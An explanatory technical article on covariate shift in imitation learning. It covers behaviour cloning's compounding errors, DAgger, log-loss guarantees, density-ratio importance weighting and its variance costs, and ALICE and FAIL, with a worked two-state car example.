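# Density-ratio reweighting for covariate shift in imitation learning

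## Why a policy trained on demonstrations meets unfamiliar states

Imitation learning trains a model to do a task by copying an expert, which may be a human driver, a slow but accurate planning program or a large language model. Engineers record what the expert does, fit the model to the records and then let it act on its own. They don't have to define a measure of success, and a fairly small number of demonstrations is often enough. But the model's actions affect which situations it meets next, so after a few mistakes it can end up in situations that the expert rarely or never demonstrated. One remedy, density-ratio reweighting, gives extra weight in training to the demonstrated situations that the model will meet more often than the expert did.

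### Terms and notation

A task runs for T steps, where T is called the horizon. At each step, the machine is in a state s, which is everything relevant about its situation (for a car, its position, its speed and the colour of the traffic light), and takes an action a. The action, together with chance, determines the next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The expert supplies the demonstrations, and the learner is the policy trained to imitate them.

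A policy's state distribution is how often it visits each state over many runs, either at one time step or averaged over all T steps. The averaged distributions for the expert and the learner are d_E(s) and d_L(s). Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps. In imitation learning the costs are usually hidden, so the learner has only the expert's states and actions to learn from. The aim is to keep J(learner) close to J(expert) whatever the costs are.

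Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. It is supervised learning of the expert's actions on the demonstrated states, all weighted equally. If the loss counts disagreements, cloning picks the policy with the smallest value of

ε = average over s from d_E of Pr(learner's action in s differs from the expert's).

In ordinary supervised learning, a low error on held-out examples implies a low error in use, because both sets of inputs come from the same distribution. Here they do not. The training states follow d_E and the states in use follow d_L. Statisticians call this covariate shift: inputs follow different distributions in training and in use, while the right output for each input stays the same. What the expert would do in a given state has not changed, only how often that state comes up. The density ratio measures the change state by state:

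r(s) = d_L(s) / d_E(s).

An r(s) of 1 means both policies visit the state equally often, and an r(s) of 10 means the learner visits it ten times as often as the expert. The ratio bound, C, is the largest value of r(s). C is infinite if the learner reaches a state that the expert never visits.

### Keep braking if you were braking

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the shift with a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking for many steps, so the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time. A cloned policy that receives the previous action as an input learns to rely on it. This works very well on held-out demonstrations, where the previous action is always the human's, but when the policy drives the car, the previous action is its own. If the policy brakes once by mistake, its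 next input is "braking", so it brakes again and keeps braking where the human would have driven on.

A policy's actions feed back into its later inputs in two ways. Braking changes the car's speed and position, and therefore the next state. If the policy also takes its previous action as an input, it receives the braking action directly. Removing that input eliminates only the direct feedback, and Spencer and colleagues add that policies often need their past actions to behave smoothly.

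Some researchers disagree about what to call this failure. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that cloned policies misidentify the causes of the expert's actions, and proposed a method from causal inference. Spencer and colleagues reply that the policy in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so there was no hidden common cause, and cloning would have recovered the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every state. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited choice of policies, with errors concentrated in the states that the feedback leads to. They concede that a hidden cause would harm cloning even with unlimited data. If they are right about the ordinary case, the correction should target the distribution of states.

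### The performance difference lemma

The cost of an error depends on what happens after it. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the expected cost from step t to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. The recovery cost, u, is the most by which a wrong action can raise Qₜ above its value for the expert's action.

Now let πₖ be the policy under which the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert for the rest. Then π₀ is the expert and π_T is the learner, and the gap between them is a sum of small changes:

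J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ from k = 1 to T of [J(πₖ) − J(πₖ₋₁)].

The policies πₖ and πₖ₋₁ differ only at step k. Both arrive there by following the learner, so both face the learner's distribution of states, and in both the expert finishes the episode. Their difference in cost is therefore the extra cost of the learner's action at step k, which gives the performance difference lemma:

J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ from t = 1 to T of E[Qₜ(sₜ, learner's action) − Qₜ(sₜ, expert's action)],

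where sₜ is the state that the learner reaches at step t. In words, the learner's total shortfall is the sum, over the states it visits itself, of what each of its actions would cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for infinite-horizon episodes with discounted rewards. They also pointed out a "measure mismatch", in which the performance gap between two policies is an average over one policy's states, but training may have controlled the averaged quantity only over another policy's states. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a short recursive proof of the lemma and its finite-horizon form. The step-by-step argument above follows Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online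 Learning*.

Suppose first that the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits itself. Steps where they agree add nothing to the sum, and each disagreement adds at most u, so

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1. In the worst case, even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, and u can be as large as T.

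Cloning controls a different ε, the rate of disagreement on the expert's states. The lemma holds for any two policies, so we can exchange their roles and average over the expert's states instead. The price is that the learner, and no longer the expert, now finishes the episode after each disagreement. Nothing in its training ensures that it can recover, since the demonstrations may contain no examples of recovery. One disagreement can then cost 1 at every remaining step, up to T in all. With an expected Tε disagreements along the expert's path, the bound becomes

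J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Ross and colleagues state the result in this form, with the loss on the expert's states, and credit it to Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Spencer and colleagues mistakenly state the same theorem with the loss on the learner's own states. Their version is true, since u never exceeds T, but it gives no guarantee for cloning because cloning does not measure that loss.

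The square is not an artefact of a loose proof. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. It errs with probability ε when the previous symbol it receives is correct, and then has to run on its own output. The expected number of mistakes over T symbols is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to about 4.7 mistakes. If the errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.1.

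### A car on the road or on the verge

A two-state example makes these quantities easy to compute. A car is either on the road or on the verge, and in each state one action is right and one is wrong.

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| On the road: chance of moving to the verge | 0.01 | 0.113 |
| On the verge: chance of returning to the road | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The expert always takes the right action, and the learner can be only one of two policies. Policy A takes the right action on the road but always takes the wrong one on the verge. Policy B takes the wrong action in 5% of road steps but takes the right one on the verge.

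Let p be the chance per step that a car on the road leaves it, q the chance per step that a car on the verge returns, and v the share of time the car spends on the verge. In the long run the car leaves the road as often as it returns, so (1 − v)p = vq, which gives v = p/(p + q). For the expert, v is 0.01/0.50, or 2%. Policy A leaves the road as rarely as the expert but returns with probability only 0.04, so v is 0.01/0.05, or 20%. Policy B leaves with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.113 = 0.01515, so v is 0.01515/0.50515, or 3%.

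| | Share of time on the verge | Error on the expert's states | Error on its own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Policy B | 3% | 4.90% | 4.85% |

Cloning selects A because its error in the middle column is lower, at 2% against 4.9% for B. In use, however, A is wrong four times as often as B. The density ratio for policy A is 0.20/0.02 = 10 on the verge and 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, on the road.

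The lemma accounts for policy A's extra time on the verge. Suppose each step on the verge has a cost of 1. When the expert drives, a car that starts on the verge is more likely to be there at each later step than one that starts on the road. The difference in probability starts at 1 and halves at every step, so the first car spends an expected 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 more steps on the verge. A wrong action on the verge raises the chance of still being there at the next step from 0.51 to 0.96, which adds 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 to the expected cost. Policy A takes this action in 20% of its steps, so it adds 0.18 per step, exactly the difference between its 20% of steps on the verge and the expert's 2%. Averaging the same 0.9 over the expert's states would give 0.018, which is too low by a factor of 10, the density ratio on the verge.

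In this example, the accumulated cost grows quadratically only early in a drive. If A starts on the road, its chance of being on the verge after t steps is 0.2 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ). This chance rises by about 0.01 per step at first, so the accumulated cost grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time. Later the growth becomes linear, because even A gets back to the road after 25 steps on average. If there were no way back from the verge, the quadratic phase would last much longer.

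### DAgger

The direct way to control error on the learner's states is to ask the expert about them. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues, starts from a policy cloned on ordinary demonstrations. It runs that policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state visited, adds the labelled states to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and repeats. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions itself, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states. Given unlimited runs per round and a suitably convex loss, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies falls short of the expert by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy in hindsight on all the states collected. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) makes the same case for agents built on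 language models, where a teacher model supplies the labels. The difficulty is the expert's time. In driving, for example, a human has to say what the right steering would have been, at driving speed and without feeling the car respond. Spencer and colleagues regard this kind of labelling as impractical in many settings.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

For over a decade the T²ε bound was the standard reason to expect cloning to fail on long tasks. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that the choice of loss matters a great deal. They analysed cloning with the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. Summed over an episode, this is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss fits the distribution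 of entire episodes by maximum likelihood.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantee. Suppose the learner chooses from N policies, one of which is the expert's, and sees n demonstrated episodes. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of episodes is at most 2 log(N/p)/n. The Hellinger distance is zero when two distributions are identical. The horizon does not appear in this bound. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a deterministic expert, the loss in performance is at most a constant times R times this squared distance, where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. For a stochastic expert, the bound involves the distance rather than its square,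 so it shrinks more slowly as n grows.

This does not contradict the older bound, which takes ε as given. With a deterministic expert, the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path anywhere in an episode is at most Tε. The log-loss result limits that chance directly, whatever T is. If the total reward can grow with T, then R grows too and the shortfall becomes linear in T. To keep the shortfall from growing with T, the set of policies must also not become richer as the episode gets longer, as it would with a separate policy for every step.

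Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the favourable case on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. They trained each expert by reinforcement learning from the student's own base model, so that the student could represent it. Cloning matched the expert, and training on the student's own outputs improved neither accuracy nor speed further. When the student could not represent the expert (misspecification), cloning fell well short.

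The demonstrations also need to be clean. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert that, with some probability at each step, acts from a noise distribution instead. At a noise level of 20%, a 31-step demonstration is free of noise about one time in a thousand. They prove that once the noise level exceeds roughly 1/T, the number of demonstrations needed to match the clean expert from such recordings alone grows exponentially with T. If the learner can query the same noisy expert on the states it visits itself, the number needed is only polynomial in T.

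Continuous actions make the problem harder because both guarantees need the learner to reproduce the expert's action exactly most of the time, and a steering angle that is off by a thousandth of a degree already counts as a disagreement. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct control problems where any smooth, deterministic learner does exponentially worse in use than its error on the expert's states would suggest, even though the system damps small disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies can avoid this failure, including those that commit to a chunk of several actions at a time. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations can also prevent it. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) likewise finds that errors can grow as fast as 2 to the power T, and attributes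 part of the benefit of chunking to predicting actions from earlier states, which helps even without a shorter effective horizon.

The comparison with DAgger also depends on how one counts the expert's effort. If effort is counted per episode, no method can in general beat log-loss cloning. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts each labelled state, and proves that a DAgger variant that labels one state per round then does better than cloning if the recovery cost is low.

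The driver in the example fails the main condition, since neither A nor B is the expert. Cloning with log loss would still choose B, because A gives the expert's action on the verge a probability of zero, which makes its log loss infinite. But if A took the expert's action on the verge one time in ten, its log loss on the expert's states would be 0.046, compared with 0.050 for B. Cloning would then choose A again, and the car would spend over 10% of its time on the verge.

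## Correcting covariate shift by weighting the training data

Cloning gave too little weight to mistakes on the verge because only 2% of the demonstrated states were there. The obvious fix is to give each of those examples more weight. Statisticians worked out how much more for ordinary supervised learning, where the training inputs come from one fixed distribution and the test inputs from another. In imitation learning, the test distribution changes whenever the policy does, and engineers usually have to estimate the ratio of their densities. However, the basic results are easiest to follow when both distributions are fixed and the ratio is known.

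### The importance-weighting identity

Let ℓ(s) be the learner's expected loss in state s, for example its probability of disagreeing with the expert there. Under covariate shift the expert's behaviour in each state stays the same, so ℓ(s) is the same function in training and in use. The quantity of interest is the average of ℓ over the learner's states. Multiplying and dividing each term by d_E(s) gives

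Σ d_L(s) ℓ(s) = Σ d_E(s) × [d_L(s)/d_E(s)] × ℓ(s) = Σ d_E(s) r(s) ℓ(s),

where the sums run over all states (for continuous states, integrals replace them). The last expression is an average over the expert's states, so the demonstrations are enough to estimate it. With n demonstrated states, the estimate is (1/n) Σ r(sᵢ) ℓ(sᵢ). In code, this means multiplying each example's loss by its density ratio before averaging. Drawing the examples for each training step in proportion to their ratios has the same effect on average.

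Dividing by d_E(s) requires the expert to visit every state that the learner visits. *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) states this condition as a requirement that the support of the training distribution contain the support of the test distribution. When the condition fails, the weighted average omits the uncovered states. Suppose the expert in the car example never left the road, while policy A still spent 20% of its time on the verge. Every demonstration would then have a weight of 0.8, and A, which makes no mistakes on the road, would have a weighted loss of zero. This problem can be detected from the weights, which should average exactly 1 over the expert's states. The missing 0.2 is the share of time that A spends in states with no demonstrations.

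The identity also requires ℓ(s) to be the same under both distributions. If the expert reacts to something the learner cannot observe, the expert's typical action for a given observation may differ between the two distributions, and weighting the observations cannot correct for that.

Choosing the policy with the smallest weighted training loss is called importance-weighted risk minimisation. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, developed its basic theory for models fitted by maximum likelihood. As the number of examples grows, the weighted estimate converges to the model in the class with the lowest expected loss on the test distribution, whereas the unweighted estimate converges to the best model for the training distribution, which may differ. Shimodaira also showed that if the class does not contain the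 true model, the density ratio is the best possible weight in the limit of unlimited data.

### The car again

This example uses policy A's state distribution as a fixed target, so the weights are A's density ratios from before, 0.816 on the road and 10 on the verge. Each loss below is the state's share of the expert's distribution times the policy's error rate in that state, also multiplied by the weight if the loss is weighted.

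| | Road | Verge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, unweighted | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Policy B, unweighted | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Policy A, weighted | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Policy B, weighted | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

A has the lower loss without weights, but with them B's loss is one fifth of A's. The target distribution here is the states A visits, so A's weighted loss of 0.20 is exactly its error rate when it drives the car itself. B's weighted loss of 0.04 is its error rate on A's states, not on the states B would visit when driving.

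Weighting also corrects the log-loss example, where cloning narrowly preferred a variant of A that acts correctly on the verge one time in ten. With that variant's state distribution as the target, the verge weight is 5.3. B is then preferred, with a weighted log loss of 0.046 compared with the variant's 0.24.

### When weighting changes the answer

If the candidates also include the expert's own policy, its disagreement rate is zero in both states, so no other candidate can do better under any weights, including equal ones. The same holds for log loss with a stochastic expert. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that in any given state, a policy's expected log loss exceeds that of the true action probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative. The expert's policy is therefore at least as good as any other in every state, and so in every average over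 states.

Weights change the best choice of model only if the model class is misspecified, because the learner then has to accept errors somewhere and the weights determine where. Shimodaira showed that when the model is correctly specified, equal weights are asymptotically optimal among all weightings.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every possible method. Their result uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much one example reveals, on average, about each parameter of the model. Let I_E be this matrix on the training distribution and I_L the matrix on the test distribution. For a correctly specified parametric model that satisfies some smoothness conditions, and once n is large enough, the unweighted estimate has an excess loss on the test distribution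 of at most a constant times

Tr(I_L I_E⁻¹)/n,

up to a logarithmic factor. Here Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The density ratio may be unbounded.

For a policy with one free parameter per state, the trace is the sum of the density ratios. In the car example that would be 0.816 + 10 = 10.8, compared with 2 if there were no shift, so the learner would need about 5.4 times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. Weighting could not reduce that number, because each weight only multiplies one parameter's share of the loss by a constant, which doesn't move the minimum.

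In models that share parameters across states, weighting can do serious harm. Ge and colleagues give the example of linear regression with normally distributed inputs whose mean shifts between training and test. With ten input dimensions, unit variances and a shift of three standard deviations, the trace for unweighted maximum likelihood is 19, compared with 10 without the shift. For weighted maximum likelihood, the corresponding figure is about 103,000, based on the asymptotic variance that Shimodaira derived. Both estimates converge to the right answer, but the weighted one needs thousands of times more data because a handful of examples with huge weights dominate it.

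When the model is misspecified, the weighted estimate can be better than the unweighted one. Ge and colleagues construct cases where the weighted estimate converges to the right model and the unweighted one to the wrong model. Their finite-sample guarantee for the weighted estimate requires a finite ratio bound C, and they prove the estimate optimal only for specially chosen distributions and model classes. They argue that the well-specified case is more relevant because modern models are so expressive, but this argument is weaker for a small student that imitates a much larger teacher. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, cite a 2023 result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that weighting can be necessary even for non-parametric models, whose complexity grows with the data, if they are misspecified.

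### The price in variance

The weighted loss is right on average, but it can be much noisier than an ordinary average. Suppose n independent measurements have the same variance and we average them with weights r(sᵢ). The result is about as precise as an equally weighted average of

(Σ r(sᵢ))² / Σ r(sᵢ)²

measurements. This is the effective sample size. Since the ratio averages 1 over the expert's states, the formula is close to n divided by the average of r² over those states, the second moment E[r²]. In the car example,

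E[r²] = 0.98 × 0.816² + 0.02 × 10² = 2.65,

so the effective sample size is 1/2.65, or 38% of the actual one. A thousand demonstrated states are worth about 380.

The formula assumes that the losses are unrelated to the weights, and it can be far too optimistic when they are related. All of A's mistakes are on the verge, where the weights are largest. A thousand independent demonstrated states would include about 20 from the verge, give or take four or five, so the estimate of A's weighted loss is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.044. Measuring A's error directly on states that A visits would give the same precision with only 82 states. Real demonstrations give even less precision than independent ones, because consecutive states in an episode are similar and so each adds less information.

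Small samples can also mislead in the other direction. Among 100 independent demonstrated states, there is a 13% chance that none is on the verge. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size computed from the data is the full 100 and A has a weighted loss of zero, even though the weighting has corrected nothing.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned the second moment into a guarantee. Suppose the learner chooses from N policies, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the ratio is at most C. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, every policy in the class satisfies

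true loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2C log(N/p)/(3n) + √(2 E[r²] log(N/p)/n).

The ratio bound appears only in the first of the two extra terms, which shrinks as 1/n. The second term depends on the second moment of the ratio and shrinks as 1/√n, so it soon dominates. For the two policies of the car example, with 10,000 independent states and 95% confidence, the extra terms add up to 0.047, compared with 0.027 without any shift. A matching lower bound also depends on the second moment. Under mild conditions, there is a fixed positive probability that the weighted loss of some policy in the class is wrong by at least √((E[r²] − 1)/(4n)).

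The ratio is often unbounded even when two distributions are nearly identical. Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. Their ratio exceeds any limit far enough out in the tail, but such points almost never occur. The second moment for a shift of m standard deviations is e raised to the power m², which is 1.0025 here, so weighting does practically no harm. Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound for unbounded ratios. It requires only a finite second moment and a class of limited complexity, but it shrinks more slowly, as n to the power −3/8. Halving the error then takes about 6.3 times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

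By the same formula, the effective sample size can fall sharply as the dimension grows. A shift of one standard deviation in a single input gives a second moment of the weights of e, about 2.7. If ten independent inputs all shift by that much, the second moments multiply to e¹⁰, about 22,000, and 100,000 examples have an effective sample size of less than five.

If the test distribution is much wider than the training distribution, the second moment of the weights is infinite. For normal distributions, this happens when the training standard deviation is 71% of the test standard deviation or less. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios above and below this threshold in a two-dimensional classification task where no available classifier was perfect. Weighted learning succeeded fairly quickly at 75%, but at 30% the error after 5,000 examples was still close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

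### Networks that fit all their training data

A large neural network can often fit every training example after enough passes over the data. Weighting the examples may then have no effect, because no errors remain to trade off against one another.

Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data and on photographs of cats and dogs, and they fine-tuned the language model BERT to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the photograph experiments, the weight of one class relative to the other ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. They weighted classes rather than inputs, but the question about optimisation is the same.

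Early in training the weights had a strong effect, and the networks assigned more images to the heavily weighted class. The effect faded with further passes, and after 1,000 passes there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images that a network labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models trained with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights mattered no more than changing the random seed. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the network memorised the wrong labels too. Removing examples of one class did shift the predictions, and weighting the remaining examples more heavily did not undo that shift.

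This follows from the shape of the log loss. For an example that the network already classifies correctly, the loss is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where the margin m measures how confidently the network gives the right answer. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives e^−(m − log w), which is equivalent to requiring an extra margin of log w. Even a weight of 256 adds only 5.5. Once the network fits every training example, further training increases all the margins without limit, so a fixed difference of 5.5 becomes negligible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give another explanation in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Weighting an example by a whole number is equivalent to repeating it that many times. For separable data and a linear classifier, gradient descent tends towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, and repeating an example does not move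 that boundary.

Policies with continuous actions usually train on squared error instead, and a different argument leads to the same conclusion. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) start with a linear model that has more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits all the examples, so training ends there whatever the weights. Zhai and colleagues prove that very wide networks behave in nearly the same way. Their theorems also cover weights that change during training, as long as they converge to positive values, so updating the weights along with the policy does not by itself avoid the problem.

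With a well-specified model, weighting is unnecessary because the unweighted fit already converges to the expert's policy. But a network that has fitted every demonstration may still act badly in states between them, and weighting does not correct this.

Later work has found several conditions under which weights keep their effect:

- **Early stopping.** Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that weights influence how fast training converges even when they do not influence where it ends. Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 passes for the effect to settle in BERT, which engineers normally fine-tune for three or four. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found a strong effect early in training that later dissipated.
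- **Regularisation.** An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, stops the margins from growing forever and restored part of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. For squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.
- **A different loss.** Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail of the log loss with a polynomial one, such as 1/m. A weight then multiplies the margin an example needs instead of adding to it, and its influence survives however large the margins grow. In image experiments, this loss with weights beat weighted log loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Their theory favours weights equal to the cube of the usual ratio for the 1/m loss, whereas the common practice of flattening uses a power below 1.

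In imitation learning, the effect of weighting therefore depends largely on whether the policy can reach zero training loss. It can't if the policy class is too small or if the expert acts differently on different visits to the same state. A large network trained for many passes on demonstrations from a consistent expert often can reach it. Byrd and Lipton mention an imitation-learning algorithm by Kostrikov and colleagues that should in theory have used importance weights but worked well in experiments without them.

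Byrd and Lipton raise a practical difficulty with the results on regularisation. If the weights work only with a penalty or a stopping time, the strength of the correction depends on a setting that engineers normally choose for other reasons. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study kernel regression, a flexible method that is easier to analyse than a neural network. They prove that weighting with a suitable penalty or stopping time achieves close to the best possible convergence rate, even when the ratio is unbounded and has to be estimated. The result requires the ratio to have a finite moment of order somewhat above two, and it requires plenty of unlabelled inputs from both distributions.

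There is no comparable theorem for when to stop training a deep network, but engineers can compare settings on held-out demonstrations if they weight those too. Policy A would score better on an unweighted validation set, just as it did on the unweighted training loss. Kimura and Hino show that importance-weighted cross-validation gives an almost unbiased estimate of the loss on the test distribution. However, it has the same variance problem as weighted training, and they cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which importance-weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

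## The reweighted imitation loss and when it can help

DAgger controls error on the learner's own states by asking the expert what to do in them. Spencer and colleagues looked for a method with the same kind of guarantee that needs nothing more from the expert after the demonstrations. Their family of algorithms, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), instead uses a simulator, a program that computes the next state from any state and action. "Cached" means that engineers record the demonstrations once and reuse them. Running the learner in the simulator shows which states it reaches, and the demonstrations supply the expert's actions in those states, as long as the expert went there too. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a well-known method from 2016, also needs a simulator and recorded demonstrations.

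### The weighted loss

The simplest version of ALICE weights the demonstrations by a separate density ratio at each time step. Let d_E,t(s) and d_L,t(s) be the expert's and the learner's chances of being in state s at step t, and let rₜ(s) = d_L,t(s)/d_E,t(s). Let e(s) be the probability that the learner's action in s differs from the expert's. The loss at step t is

Lₜ = Σ d_E,t(s) rₜ(s) e(s).

If the ratio is exact, the importance-weighting identity makes this equal to Σ d_L,t(s) e(s), the learner's rate of disagreement on the states it reaches itself. Training replaces e(s) with a smooth loss that is never smaller than e(s).

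If the trained learner has Lₜ ≤ ε at every step, the performance difference lemma gives the same bound as before for errors on the learner's own states:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

This has the same form as DAgger's guarantee. Estimating the ratio adds an error term, which a later section derives. The ratio also depends on the policy it helps to train, so training must proceed in stages or rounds.

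The ε in this bound is the weighted loss the learner achieves, and weighting does not ensure that it is small. In the car example, if policy A were the only one available, weighting would raise its measured loss from 0.02 to 0.20 but leave its driving unchanged. Weighting helps in the example because policy B is also available. B disagrees with the expert in 4.85% of its own steps, so with u = 0.9 the bound allows an extra cost of 0.044 per step. B's true extra cost is only 0.01 per step, because all its mistakes are on the road, where a wrong action adds a cost of 0.103 × 2 = 0.206.

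### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes by whether the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the ratio bound C is finite. They assume unlimited demonstrations to separate compounding errors from sampling errors.

In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy. Behavior cloning can then reduce its error to zero, which leaves no covariate shift to correct. The recommended approach in this regime is to collect as much data as possible and use a flexible policy class.

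In what they call the Goldilocks regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy, so some error is unavoidable, but the expert visits every state that the learner reaches, if only rarely. C is then finite, and even plain cloning has a better guarantee than T²ε. Let ε now be the cloned policy's rate of disagreement on the expert's states, averaged over the T steps. The extra cost at step t is at most

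u Σ d_L,t(s) e(s) = u Σ d_E,t(s) rₜ(s) e(s) ≤ uC Σ d_E,t(s) e(s).

The equality is the importance-weighting identity again, and the inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one. Summing over the steps gives TCuε. The older bound still applies because no step costs more than 1, so

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

TCuε is smaller than T²ε once T exceeds Cu. For policy A, C is 10 and u is 0.9, so this happens after nine steps. Over a 1,000-step drive that starts on the road, TCuε is 180, and A's true extra cost is 176. T²ε is 20,000, which is uninformative because the total cost of the drive can't exceed 1,000.

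In the bounds TCuε and uTε, ε is the error on the expert's states in the first and on the learner's states in the second. A policy with an error of ε on the expert's states can have a weighted loss of up to Cε. Weighting therefore removes the factor C only if the class also contains a policy that makes few errors on the states it visits itself, and if training finds that policy.

The size of C also limits how useful weighting can be. If C is 2, the cloned policy's error on its own states is at most twice its error on the expert's, so there is little to gain. If C is 10,000, cloning may fail badly, but the weighted loss may be very noisy because the demonstrations may contain only a handful of examples from the states that matter. This second problem doesn't appear under the assumption of unlimited data, where a state counts as covered even if the expert visits it once in a million steps.

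The hard regime combines misspecification with an infinite C, which means that the learner reaches some state the expert never visits. Reweighting can't help there because the loss contains no example from that state to weight. No other way of processing the demonstrations can help either. Two experts could act identically except in that state, where one brakes and the other accelerates. Their demonstrations would be the same, so a learner would get the same policy from either expert, and for at least one of them that policy would be wrong in that state at least half the time.

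Training a stand-in for the expert on the same demonstrations does not avoid the problem either. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated robots, reproducing the expert by cloning or by a variant of GAIL, then using the copy to supply actions in states the learner visited. Over ten random seeds, the learner usually either performed about as well as the copy or failed completely. They attribute the failures to states the copy had never learned to handle.

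Spencer and colleagues conclude that in the hard regime a cost of order T²ε is inevitable unless the expert answers queries. That is true in the worst case, but their second loss uses a simulator, which contains information about the missing states that is absent from the demonstrations.

### Matching the next state instead of the action

A learner that has strayed can look for an action that takes it back to where the expert would be, even if it has never seen the expert act from its current state. FAIL, an algorithm that Wen Sun and colleagues introduced in 2019 and that Spencer and colleagues include in their family, uses this idea to train a separate policy for each time step. At step t, it runs the earlier policies in the simulator to produce the learner's current states, then searches for a policy whose next states resemble the expert's states at step t + 1.

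To measure the resemblance, an adversary picks a function f from a set F so as to make the following difference as large as possible:

average of f over the learner's next states − average of f over the expert's states at step t + 1.

These averages are called moments. The method needs only the expert's states, not the actions. If F includes the expert's expected future cost, a small difference in moments means that the learner's next states are about as promising as the expert's.

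The guarantee is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + 2T(ε + ε_B),

where ε is the largest remaining difference at any step. The factor of 2 arises because the extra cost of an action depends on two mismatches, one between the learner's and the expert's states before the action and one between their states after it. To control the earlier mismatch, F must be rich enough to express what the expected future cost looks like one step earlier, when the expert is about to act. The term ε_B, called the inherent Bellman error, measures how far F falls short of this in the worst case.

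This bound replaces C with an assumption called one-step recoverability, which requires that, from any distribution of states, some available policy can bring the difference down to ε in a single step. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a very strong requirement. The car example does not meet it, because a car on the verge stays there with probability 0.51 even under the expert's action, whereas the expert's usual share of time on the verge is 0.02.

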